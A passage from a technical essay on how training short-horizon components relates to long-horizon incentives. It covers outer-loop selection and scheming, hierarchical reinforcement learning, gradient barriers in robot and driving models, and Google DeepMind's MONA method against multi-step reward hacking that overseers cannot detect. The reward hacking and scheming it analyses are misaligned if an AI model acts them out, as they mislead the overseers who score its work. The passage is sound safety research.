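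The strength of this pressure depends on how often developers select and how many versions they compare. Carlsmith expects outer loops often to be much weaker than gradient descent, and expects the loosest of them, in which researchers try out algorithms and keep what works, to be weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. Picking the best of eight models gives at most three bits of information, whereas a single gradient step can adjust every weight. Cost also limits outer loops. *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (2026) estimates that evolutionary outer loops cost roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as the training they wrap, but notes that they can optimise objectives that gradient training cannot optimise directly.

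More frequent selection does not always favour the long term, either. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes greedy selection as a key weakness of population-based training, because learners that improve quickly displace learners that would have done better later. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) found that some simulated hopping robots learned only to stand still. To avoid encouraging short-sighted behaviour early on, it started with a selection interval of 5 million steps and shortened it to 1 million during training. In the game against one's past self, cooperation is rewarded on the next step, so even the shortest interval can favour it. When a benefit takes millions of steps to appear, frequent selection removes learners before they reach it.

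Choosing a model once, at the end of training, avoids that problem but allows only one round of selection. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft. Developers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. This rule would favour an agent that could sacrifice earlier games to play the last one better, even if the agents' own training treated every game as a separate episode.

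## Managers and subpolicies in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers built learners from short-horizon parts long before language models existed. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task between an upper policy, which periodically picks a subtask, and one or more lower policies, which carry it out step by step. In a robot that delivers parcels inside a building, the upper policy might choose the next room while the lower one steers the robot there.

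Splitting control between an upper and a lower policy makes credit assignment easier. If the only reward arrives after 1,000 moves, an upper policy that decides once every ten moves has only 100 decisions to credit, and a lower policy with its own local reward can learn from each ten-move stretch. But designers must then choose whether to train the lower policy on that local reward or on the result of the whole task. Researchers have tried both for three decades, and both have predictable drawbacks.

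### Feudal learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed a strict version of the local approach. The learner had to find a goal in a maze. One manager covered the whole maze, four managers below it covered a quarter each, and each further level divided every region into quarters. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or a search inside the current one. The level below carried out the order by issuing finer orders, and only the lowest level moved the learner. Each manager was a Q-learner whose actions were the orders it could give.

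Two rules governed the hierarchy:

- **Reward hiding.** A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the order, whether or not the order was a good one. A sub-manager that disobeys and happens to reach the goal earns nothing.
- **Information hiding.** Each level receives a description of the maze only as detailed as its own choices require. It has no access to the orders given two levels above it or to the choices made two levels below.

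Reward hiding amounts to setting the weight on the outcome to 0 in the note-taker example. It lets the lower levels learn to get around the maze before the learner has found the goal. On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal learner started slower than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, and then overtook it. The same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. By then the feudal learner could make moves that the old goal had never required, such as crossing east from one quarter to another, whereas ordinary Q-learning had learned only about routes to the old goal. Dayan and Hinton had put little effort into tuning either system, so the size of the advantage doesn't mean much.

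The rules also have a drawback. At one square, the trained learner moved north although south was better, which Dayan and Hinton blamed on the way they had divided the maze. A manager that orders a move south gets the same result wherever the learner crosses the border, even if one crossing point is much better for the next part of the route. Dayan and Hinton considered this a serious problem because what happens next can depend on details that the upper level never receives, which may make some tasks insoluble.

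### The two doors

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gave the problem a precise form. In MAXQ the programmer divides a task into subtasks, each with its own condition for ending, and the learner estimates the value of each choice within a subtask in two pieces:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while subtask a runs from state s. C(i, s, a) is the expected reward after a ends, up to the point where its parent subtask i ends. In Dietterich's example, a taxi must fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each move has a reward of −1, and delivery adds 20. Fetching takes 2 moves and delivering takes 8, so V for fetching is −2, C is 12, and the whole trip is worth 10. V leaves out the delivery because the fetching subtask ends at the pickup.

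When a programmer divides a task into subtasks, there are two standards for a good policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits that division. Recursive optimality is a weaker standard, which requires only that each subtask's policy be the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses.

Dietterich illustrated the difference with a robot that starts in one room and must reach a goal in the next, with a penalty of 1 for every move. The left room has two doors. Suppose the near door is 3 steps away and leaves 10 more to the goal, while the far door is 5 steps away and leaves 4. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal. An exit policy trained only on its own subtask takes the near door, so the robot needs 3 + 10 = 13 steps. An exit policy trained on the full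 task takes the far door, so the robot needs 5 + 4 = 9. The 13-step route is recursively optimal, but only the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal.

If training counts the steps in the second room with weight w, the weighted total is 3 + 10w steps through the near door and 5 + 4w through the far door. The far door's total is lower when w is above ⅓. The note-taker example had the same tradeoff, with a threshold of 0.25.

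The exit policy makes this mistake because its return counts rewards only up to the door, not because of discounting. A policy that gets a reward of −1 per move until it reaches the goal prefers the 9-step route at any discount factor above 0, since the longer route only adds four more penalized moves. A component can therefore be short-sighted even when training counts every reward inside its own step without discounting.

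Dietterich also described a repair, in which the programmer adds a made-up reward, called a pseudo-reward, for the state in which a subtask ends. If leaving by the near door earns −10 and leaving by the far door earns −4, the exit policy compares −13 with −9 and takes the far door. Its training still stops at the door, but its score there includes an estimate of what follows. Someone has to supply these numbers, though. In 1995, Dean and Lin had proposed guessing them, solving the task, correcting the guesses and solving it again, and had proved that this converges to the hierarchically optimal policy. Dietterich objected that the repeated solving may take as long as learning the undivided task. In practice he gave 0 to acceptable endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others.

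Like the advantage of note B, the right pseudo-reward depends on the component that comes next. If a badly trained policy in the second room still takes 12 steps from the far door, the near door is better for now.

Given these difficulties, it may seem odd that Dietterich settled for recursive optimality. His reason was reuse. A subtask solved without regard to its context can serve in many tasks, and one tuned to a particular continuation may not. Suppose the robot sometimes has a second goal, 4 steps from the near door and 10 from the far one:

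| Exit policy | Steps to first goal | Steps to second goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest door | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Trained on the first goal only | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Receives the destination as an input | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The policy trained end-to-end on the first goal performs worst of the three when both goals matter equally. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes the third row as a strength of MAXQ. Designers can get hierarchical optimality by passing relevant facts about the wider task to the subtasks that need it, and leave the other subtasks context-free.

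A system may also never finish its task even when each subtask's policy is optimal by its own score. Dietterich imagined letting the robot move west as well, and ending the right-room subtask whenever the robot reached the goal or left the room, which is a natural way to define it. From most squares in the right room a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves. The exit subtask then sends it back in, and the two subtasks alternate forever. Counting only the goal as success would fix this maze, but Dietterich warned that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

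### Options trained on the task return

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed the need for hand-written subtasks. It uses options, a standard formalism in which each subpolicy has a rule giving its probability of stopping in each state, and an upper policy picks the next option when one stops. Earlier methods usually gave each option a subgoal and rewarded it for getting there. Bacon and colleagues objected that this ignores how a change to one option affects the overall objective. The option-critic trains the subpolicies, stopping rules and upper policy together on the task's discounted return, and the programmer chooses only the number of options.

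An option trained this way would take the far door. When an option may stop on reaching a state s′, the algorithm credits it with

U = (1 − β) × Q(s′, option) + β × V(s′)

where β is the probability of stopping, Q is the value of carrying on with the same option and V is the value of letting the upper policy choose again. An option that always stops at the doors receives the value of whatever comes next, −10 or −4, so nobody has to write a pseudo-reward.

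Bacon and colleagues tested the option-critic on a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal, and the option-critic recovered faster than learners without options, averaged over 350 runs. With four or eight options, the options tended to end near the doorways, which designers had previously picked by hand as subgoals. With deep networks, the option-critic also beat an earlier agent without options on three of four Atari games.

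The options shrank during training because of how the stopping rule is updated. The update changes the probability of stopping in proportion to −(Q − V), so an option that is worse than the alternatives becomes more likely to stop. If the upper policy always picks the best option, V equals the highest Q, and Q − V is never above zero. The update can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. The task return gives no incentive to keep options long, because single moves are enough to solve any such task optimally.

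They countered this by adding 0.01 to Q − V. With this margin, an option worth 0.005 less than the best one becomes more likely to continue instead of more likely to stop. The deliberation cost, which *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes to Harb and others, gives a reason for such a margin. Deciding whether to switch takes computation, so another option should have to be better by a set amount before it takes over.

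Options can also collapse the opposite way, with one option learning the whole task while the rest go unused. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same stopping rule, which suppresses an option that looks worse before the learner has explored it properly. It also describes a third outcome, in which several options become nearly identical. It proposes an extra reward for options that behave differently from one another and a new objective for stopping.

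All of these fixes add a term that the task itself does not supply. The evidence fits Ought's prediction about end-to-end training fairly well. The options began without any assigned meaning, and training on the final result did not reliably keep them separate or long-lasting, let alone give them meaning.

Much of this evidence comes from researchers who were proposing their own remedies. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, ran a more direct test on the four rooms. They compared the option-critic with a version that had to choose again after every move, so no option lasted longer than one move. Both versions trained with a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes ended after at most 1,000 moves.

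| Number of options | Steps to goal, learned stopping | Steps to goal, stopping after every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Adding options greatly improved performance, but almost none of the improvement came from options lasting longer than one move. Liu and Jing attributed it to extra options compensating for a learning failure. With the original settings, each update was so large that a subpolicy often locked onto the first action that looked good in a state and never tried another. A typical option was locked onto a wrong action in about three fifths of states. Adding options did not make any single option better, but it reduced the probability that all of them had failed in the same state from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When Liu and Jing made 10% of moves random during training, a single option reached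 the goal in 36.5 steps.

These results come mostly from a grid with 104 squares, and the neural-network versions of the experiments were inconsistent on learned stopping. The results still weaken the most cited demonstration that subpolicies trained on return become useful, longer-lasting skills. In the four rooms, the subpolicies seem to have worked mainly as redundant copies.

### Goals that keep their meaning

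In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues at DeepMind tried to keep the two levels distinct while training both at once. Their system has a Manager and a Worker. The Manager turns the screen image into an internal state, a list of numbers, and outputs a goal, the direction in which that state should change. The Worker picks the moves.

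The architecture in "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" is differentiable, so its designers could have trained the whole system end to end, adjusting the Manager's goals with gradients from the Worker's moves. They didn't, because the goals would have lost their meaning and become "just internal latent variables of the model." A goal would then be any list of numbers that makes the Worker choose better moves, much like MuZero's internal states.

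They therefore blocked the gradient from the Worker to the Manager and trained the Manager with a rule of its own:

change in goal ∝ A × ∇ cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ)

Here gₜ is the goal, sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ is the change in the internal state over the next ten steps, and cos measures how closely the two directions agree. A is how much better the run went than expected. When A is positive, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the system moved, and when A is negative, it turns the goal away from that direction. The Worker receives a local reward equal to the average agreement between goal and movement over the last ten steps.

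The Manager still learns from long-term results despite the block, because A depends on the whole discounted return. But the final result can influence the goals only through a formula that ties each goal to an observable change of state. A similar rule would train a note-taker on whether the answers were right, but only through some measure of how well the note described the document.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the best runs of this system solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while an ordinary recurrent network needed more than 300 million. The system went on to score up to 2,600 points. The goals it set in the first room corresponded to recognisable waypoints, including a ladder and a key that other researchers had picked out by hand.

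Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a version in which the Manager learned from the Worker's gradients, and it did significantly worse. This is weaker evidence for their argument than it looks, because that version also dropped the Worker's local reward, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. A transfer test is more direct evidence on whether the goals were meaningful. They took a system trained to choose a move every four frames, adjusted its timing settings, and continued training it to choose a move on every frame. It outperformed both systems trained from scratch and an ordinary network transferred in the same way, so at least some of what it had learned did not depend on the exact actions available to the Worker.

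"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" does not keep Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. Its Worker maximises the game's reward plus a weighted share of its reward for following goals. A version whose Worker received only the goal-following reward beat the other altered versions but fell short of the full system. A discount limits the Worker's horizon instead. On *Montezuma's Revenge* the discount was 0.99 for the Worker and 0.999 for the Manager, so a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps for the Worker and about 693 for the Manager. The Worker therefore looks less far ahead than the Manager, but it has a reason to follow the Manager's goals less closely when that raises the game score.

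### A manager learning over a changing worker

When both levels learn at once, the manager's training data go out of date. Suppose the manager sets a goal of moving five metres east, and the half-trained worker moves only two. The manager's data now record that this goal leads to a place two metres away. After another month of training, the worker can move the full five metres, so the old record no longer describes what happens when the manager sets that goal.

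Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* because they wanted to reuse old experience, which saves a great deal of robot time. In HIRO, their system, the manager sets a new goal every few steps, as a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and limbs. The worker's only reward is the negative of the distance between the robot's actual positions and those the goal specifies. Only the manager receives the task reward.

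HIRO updates old records by replacing the original goal with one that would have made the current worker do what the old worker did. In the example above, "five metres east" would become something like "two metres east", and the manager could learn from the record again. The algorithm compares ten candidate goals: the original, the change that actually took place, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the one under which the current worker would most probably have chosen the recorded actions.

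Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, a movable block stands between the robot and its target. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the gap and permanently closes the path, so the robot has to go around the block first and push it aside. The worker needs no foresight, because each goal is a nearby position and the manager does the planning by choosing the sequence of goals. HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts at this task, 99% in a maze and 66% in a task where the robot must push a block into a chasm and walk across it. A reconstruction of the FeUdal design scored zero on all three, though Nachum and colleagues had to build it themselves because the original code was not public. HIRO also scored zero on all three when they changed it only to use learned goals instead of plain positions. They think plain positions give the worker a usable reward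 from the start of training, before the manager's goals are any good.

The HIRO experiments also included a variant that avoids a moving target by training the worker first and then freezing it. It was the only variant to beat HIRO on a simple apple-gathering task. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, because the worker needed different skills at different stages and could no longer acquire them. Joint training therefore helped mainly where the worker had something new to learn at each stage, even though the worker never received any reward for the final result. Another variant, without the correction of old records, did surprisingly well in general but worse on the two block-pushing tasks.

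### Hierarchies in language-model agents

Since 2024 several groups have rebuilt these designs with language models, whose subgoals are sentences. The effect of training on these subgoals still depends on how the reward reaches them, even though subgoals that anyone can read, such as "heat the mug", seem to solve the problem of meaning.

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts both levels in one model. On each turn the model writes a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. The researchers trained all three jointly on the results of the task, with no reward for completing a subgoal. The subgoal is credited with all the reward earned while it was active, plus an estimate of what follows. The keep-or-switch decision is credited with the estimated difference in value between picking a new subgoal and carrying on. Each action receives credit within the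 turns its subgoal covers, and the last action before a switch is also credited with the estimated value of the state it leaves behind.

That last step is a learned version of Dietterich's repair. In the two-door maze, a trained network would assign −10 to the step through the near door and −4 to the step through the far door, values the programmer once had to guess. The credit then passes back to the earlier actions in the stretch, so the executor learns to leave a good situation for the next subgoal, even though its instructions are still short-horizon.

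Peng and colleagues tested *HiPER* on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for the best previous training method. The model switched subgoals often at first, then began to keep them for several turns. Peng and colleagues concluded that training on outcomes alone had not led to collapse.

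In October 2026 Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues reported the opposite for a smaller model in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*. They used the public *HiPER* code with Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of training, the model was replacing a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all ALFWorld turns and 60% of WebShop turns. The average subgoal lasted 1.7 turns on ALFWorld. Bacon and colleagues had seen the same collapse to single steps in 2016, but here the subgoals were in plain English.

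The remedy is also similar. Hamidi and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the credit for a keep-or-switch decision when the model drops a subgoal after one turn, or keeps it after eight turns or more. They leave the task reward and the credit for subgoals and actions alone. On ALFWorld, varying the size of the penalty gave these results:

| Penalty | Turns that dropped a one-turn-old subgoal | Task success |
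|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 83.3% |
| 0.025 | 32% | 87.2% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 90.1% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 91.4% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 87.5% |

Longer-lasting subgoals went with better results up to a point, and the gain was largest on tasks that require fetching two objects in turn, where success rose from 23% to 81%. So the collapse was a training failure, rather than the system correctly learning that subgoals are useless. The results come from three runs per setting, and Hamidi and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.1 using the same ALFWorld scores that they report. They found gains of 4 to 5 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in the original *HiPER* experiments, but did not report how long subgoals lasted in that test, so it is unclear whether the larger models had a milder form of the same problem.

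One *HiPER* run is more worrying than the averages. By the end of training, fewer than 2% of its outputs still followed the required format, so the program could hardly ever read the keep-or-switch decision. The run still succeeded on 81% of test tasks, so the success rate alone would not have revealed that the boundary between planner and executor had stopped working.

Other groups deal with the changing worker by training one level at a time. According to the summaries in Hamidi and colleagues, HiMAC (2026) trains its planner with the executor held fixed, then its executor under a fixed plan, and repeats. Multi² (2026) trains its planner on example subgoals, then keeps it fixed while the executor learns by reinforcement. HIPIF (2026) adds rewards for progress on each subgoal to the final reward, much as FeUdal Networks did for its Worker. GLIDER (2025) trains both levels first on demonstrations,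 then on recorded experience.

*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats mutual adaptation as the aim. Its planner writes a complete plan for using a set of software tools, and its executor follows the plan step by step, changing the details as results come in. Joint training encourages the planner to give as much detail as this executor requires, and the executor to learn what this planner's instructions mean. This adaptation is useful, but it may also produce instructions that work only for the executor trained alongside the planner. That could happen even if the plans are readable, since "check the file" could come to stand for a particular routine that the executor has learned. Giving the plans to an executor from a different training run would show how much of their meaning is in the words themselves.

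## Robot and driving systems: gradients blocked and gradients let through

Language-model planners and executors exchange text, so developers can train one on the other's results only through rewards. The components of robots and self-driving cars usually exchange lists of numbers, as the layers of a single network do, so backpropagation can run from the last component back to the first unless designers block it. One influential robot design blocks the gradients between two of its components, while an influential driving design lets them run from the planned path back to the parts that interpret the camera images.

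### A robot with a borrowed backbone

A vision-language model learns to describe pictures and answer questions about them, largely from web data. Developers adapt it into a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They hope the robot will inherit the original model's knowledge, including knowledge of objects the robot never handled in training.

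The robotics company Physical Intelligence built its π0 model by joining a vision-language model with about 3 billion weights, called the backbone, to a new network with 300 million, called the action expert. The action expert makes the model faster. A sister model that generates movements as tokens takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, while π0 can update its movements ten times a second. The expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth sequence of joint movements in a few steps. At every layer it attends to the backbone's hidden states, but the backbone does not attend to the expert's.

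The robot can therefore follow an instruction only as well as its backbone understands it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes this point about two later models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, whose action modules have access to the images and the instruction only through the backbone.

Joint training can damage what the vision-language backbone has already learned, because the action expert starts with random weights and gradients from its early errors flow back into the backbone. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that π0 learned slowly and followed instructions poorly. For example, when told to clear away a spoon, the robot picked up a piece of trash. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better*, hypothesizes that the expert's gradients disrupt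 the backbone's handling of language, so the model learns other correlations first.

### The stop-gradient and the replacement signal

The remedy, called knowledge insulation, starts with a stop-gradient on the hidden states that the expert takes as input, so the expert's error gradients don't change the backbone.

A stop-gradient alone would leave the backbone with nothing to learn from the robot data. Driess and colleagues therefore also train the backbone to predict the recorded movements as tokens, using a method called FAST that compresses a stretch of movement into a short token sequence. The expert cannot attend to these tokens, since it could then copy the answer. The robot doesn't need them after training, because it moves using the expert's output. With α as the weight on the expert's loss, the backbone's update is:

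- without the barrier: −∇(token loss) − α∇(expert's loss)
- with the barrier: −∇(token loss)

Training also mixes in ordinary questions about images, which help the backbone keep its earlier knowledge.

Freezing the backbone would protect that knowledge completely, but a robot with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts. Web training had not given the backbone all the information about a scene that a robot needs. With knowledge insulation, the robot learned to clear a table as fast as the token-writing model did, while π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. The extra token predictions add about 20% to training compute, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

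These comparisons with π0 change several things at once, so the cleanest test of the barrier is a version that keeps the tokens and the web data but removes the stop-gradient. Physical Intelligence reports that the insulated model beat this version at putting objects in a drawer (p = 0.049) and at folding shirts (p = 0.083), where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good. This is modest evidence, because each task had only ten attempts. The version without the barrier also did well at clearing tables when it trained on one type of robot, but got worse when it trained on many. Driess and colleagues also found that joint training can preserve instruction-following if it includes enough web data. On a public set of table-top tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and the token-writing model 0.45 (each ±0.09).

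### Separating the barrier from the tokens

Other developers soon adopted the barrier. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it to keep its ability to recognise rare instruments. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls damage from an untrained expert a known risk and insulation the standard response. But the published recipes combined the barrier with action tokens, so nobody could tell how much each contributed.

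In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly use a model that drives a simulated car. Its backbone writes a short rationale for what the car should do, and an action expert then reads the backbone's hidden states and outputs the next 6.4 seconds of acceleration and steering. They varied the barrier and the action tokens separately, training the model with and without each, and also compared three training orders. The table gives the average share of the route completed across 827 scenes.

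| What trained first | Tokens, barrier | Tokens, no barrier | No tokens, barrier | No tokens, no barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Action expert | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

Without action tokens, the gradient barrier always reduced progress. With tokens, it reduced progress considerably when both parts trained together from the start, but not when the backbone trained first, as in π0.5. Hancock and colleagues conclude that the tokens and the expert's gradients partly substitute for each other, since either one trains the backbone to represent the features that matter for movement.

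The same pattern appeared in simulated robot arms. In a reconstruction of π0.5, removing the gradient barrier raised task progress from 19.5% to 30.7% with action tokens and from 10.3% to 32.9% without them. In a second robot model, MolmoAct2, it raised progress from 22.0% to 24.3% with the tokens and from 14.5% to 36.5% without them.

These results seem to contradict those of Driess and colleagues, but differences between the tests could explain this. Hancock and colleagues worked in simulation, with one training run per condition and much less robot data than Physical Intelligence. About half of the training batches for the car and the π0.5 reconstruction were vision-language data, which may already have protected the backbone in the way the barrier was meant to. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share was only 10% in MolmoAct2. Hancock and colleagues also did not test broadly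 whether the backbone kept its older knowledge. They checked only the car's written rationales and found no consistent advantage for either design.

In the runs that used action tokens and trained one part first, the cars trained without a gradient barrier had a higher rate of at-fault collisions. A developer who chose the design by route progress alone would miss this.

### Driving systems trained through to the plan

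Developers of self-driving systems long built separate models to detect other road users, map the lanes, predict movements and plan a path. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* that the whole system should be trained for planning. Their system, UniAD, has five modules, which track vehicles and pedestrians, map the road, forecast each road user's path over the next 6 seconds, predict which patches of ground will be occupied, and plan the car's own path.

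The modules pass on internal features, a list of 256 numbers for each road user, rather than finished outputs such as boxes drawn around cars. Gradients can flow back through these lists. The tracking and mapping modules are trained first, for six passes through the data, and then all five modules are trained together for 20 passes. Each module keeps its own loss throughout, and the later modules' losses are added to it.

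Hu and colleagues compared the full system with partial versions. Plan error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Modules trained | Tracking accuracy | Lane-mapping overlap | Plan error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and mapping only | 0.355 | 0.301 | – | – |
| Planner only | – | – | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All five, as separate heads on shared features | 0.356 | 0.302 | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
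| All except occupancy, connected | 0.366 | 0.303 | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five, connected | 0.358 | 0.302 | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

By these figures, connecting the modules improved the plan and barely reduced the early modules' performance. But most of the fall in collisions came with the occupancy module. While the car is driving, a separate optimiser uses that module's predictions to move the planned path away from occupied ground, which works without joint training. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the fall in collisions comes from gradients passing between modules.

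### What joint training did to the tracker

Shen, Taş and colleagues (*Divide and Merge*, 2025) measured the same modules before and after the joint stage. Hu and colleagues had trained UniAD with fewer video frames in the second stage than in the first, which lowers tracking scores by itself, so Shen and colleagues reran it with three frames in both. They also trained a redesigned version, DMAD, which uses separate sets of features, with separate gradient paths, for what an object is and how it moves.

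| Score | UniAD before | UniAD after | DMAD before | DMAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| Tracking accuracy | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| Identity switches (fewer is better) | 816 | 1,381 | 781 | 767 |
| Lane-mapping overlap | 0.293 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.321 |

Joint training made UniAD's tracker worse and its lane mapper better. Tracking accuracy also fell by 4.8% in a second driving system, SparseDrive. UniAD's identity switches, where the tracker confuses one road user with another, rose 69%, but this is less reliable evidence that joint training harms tracking. SparseDrive made fewer identity switches after joint training, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments the count varied between 641 and 1,057 among systems with nearly the same tracking accuracy.

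Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to the tracker's limited space. To follow a car from one video frame to the next, the tracker needs only its current speed. The forecasting module reads the same 256 numbers but needs enough information to predict 6 seconds of movement, so joint training fills some of them with details of movement that don't help identify the car. To support this, they estimated how much each number contributed to recognising the type of object, and found that fewer contributed much after joint training. This is close to pre-caching in language models, where an early position uses capacity for features that only later positions use, though here the early module's own score fell measurably.

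DMAD kept its tracking accuracy through joint training and also planned better. Average plan error fell from 0.784 m to 0.625 m and collisions fell from 0.150% to 0.127%, under a different scoring protocol from Hu and colleagues'. Separation explains only part of the improvement in planning, because DMAD also improves the exchange of information between detection and mapping. The separate motion path alone reduced plan error to 0.661 m, and the exchange alone reduced it to 0.683 m.

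The plan scores are weak evidence because all of these tests are open-loop, so the system plans from recorded drives and never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD had no closed-loop test. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, two simple networks that received only the car's own recent motion, and no images, had plan errors of 0.370 m and 0.217 m, lower than those of UniAD or DMAD. With action tokens, Hancock and colleagues' designs with and without a barrier were almost equal in open-loop tests, and the difference of 0.600 against 0.703 appeared only when the car had to drive.

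Joint training remains popular in driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point, and *UniTeD* (2026) reports that a jointly trained perception and planning model beat a version that kept the two separate. But many recent driving systems also contain a pretrained vision-language model, and Hancock and colleagues list four from 2025 and 2026, including Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, that freeze this model or block the action expert's gradients from reaching it.

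### Barriers and short-sightedness

Driess and colleagues wanted to preserve knowledge and speed up training, and Shen and colleagues wanted better tracking. Neither group was trying to make a component short-sighted, and neither tested for it. Their results show that pressure for performance, which Ought predicted would pull systems towards end-to-end training, sometimes favours a barrier to gradients instead, as long as each component has a training signal suited to its job. Performance is a less stable reason than safety to keep a barrier, since a developer who builds one for performance will remove it once a test like Hancock and colleagues' shows that it lowers performance.

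Even with the expert's gradients blocked, training still pushes the backbone in these robots to prepare for later movements. The backbone learns to predict action tokens, which encode the same future movements that the expert produces, so in the driving model it learns to predict 6.4 seconds of driving whether or not the expert's gradients reach it. Gradients also still flow between the backbone's own token positions. FeUdal Networks likewise blocked gradients between Worker and Manager, while the Manager still learned from the long-term return.

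Whether or not gradients were blocked, these systems learned by imitating recorded movements, which stay the same whatever the model does. Imitation can still pass on foresight. If a person lays a shirt flat to make the next fold easier, a robot that copies the person will lay it flat too, even though its training never rewarded it for the next fold.

A stop-gradient of this kind would offer little protection if developers then trained the whole system by reinforcement learning, because it doesn't keep later rewards out of an earlier component's return. If they rewarded the driving model for completing its route, the policy gradient would favour written rationales that led the expert to drive better, whether or not they described the road accurately.

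## A test writer and a loan summarizer trained on the final result

Developers can keep a final reward from reaching an early component by leaving later rewards out of that component's return. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this on language models in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They trained each two-step system twice on the same scores, counting the second step's reward towards the first step in only one of the versions.

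Farquhar and colleagues were concerned about reward hacking that nobody can spot. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages it. This fails if the behaviour looks fine to everyone who checks it. They compare the problem to Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward imperfectly measures what the designers want, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

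### Multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy spread over several steps earns a high return, and the strategy needs at least two of those steps, neither of which is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment.

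They expect the multi-step kind to be harder to catch. There are many more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and a sequence can lead to situations no human has seen before. An early step can also spoil the evaluation of a later one. Their method therefore tries to turn the multi-step problem into the single-step one, on the assumption that people can judge one action more easily than a long plan.

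### Two objectives

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose the action aₜ that maximises its expected return, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, whereas a MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results, because approval computed from outcomes can bring the hacking back.

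The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help. In the note-taker example, note A had the better local score (0.9 against 0.8) and note B led to more correct answers. Suppose the overseer's approval is its forecast of the answerer's success rate. The result then depends on whether the overseer can see why B works:

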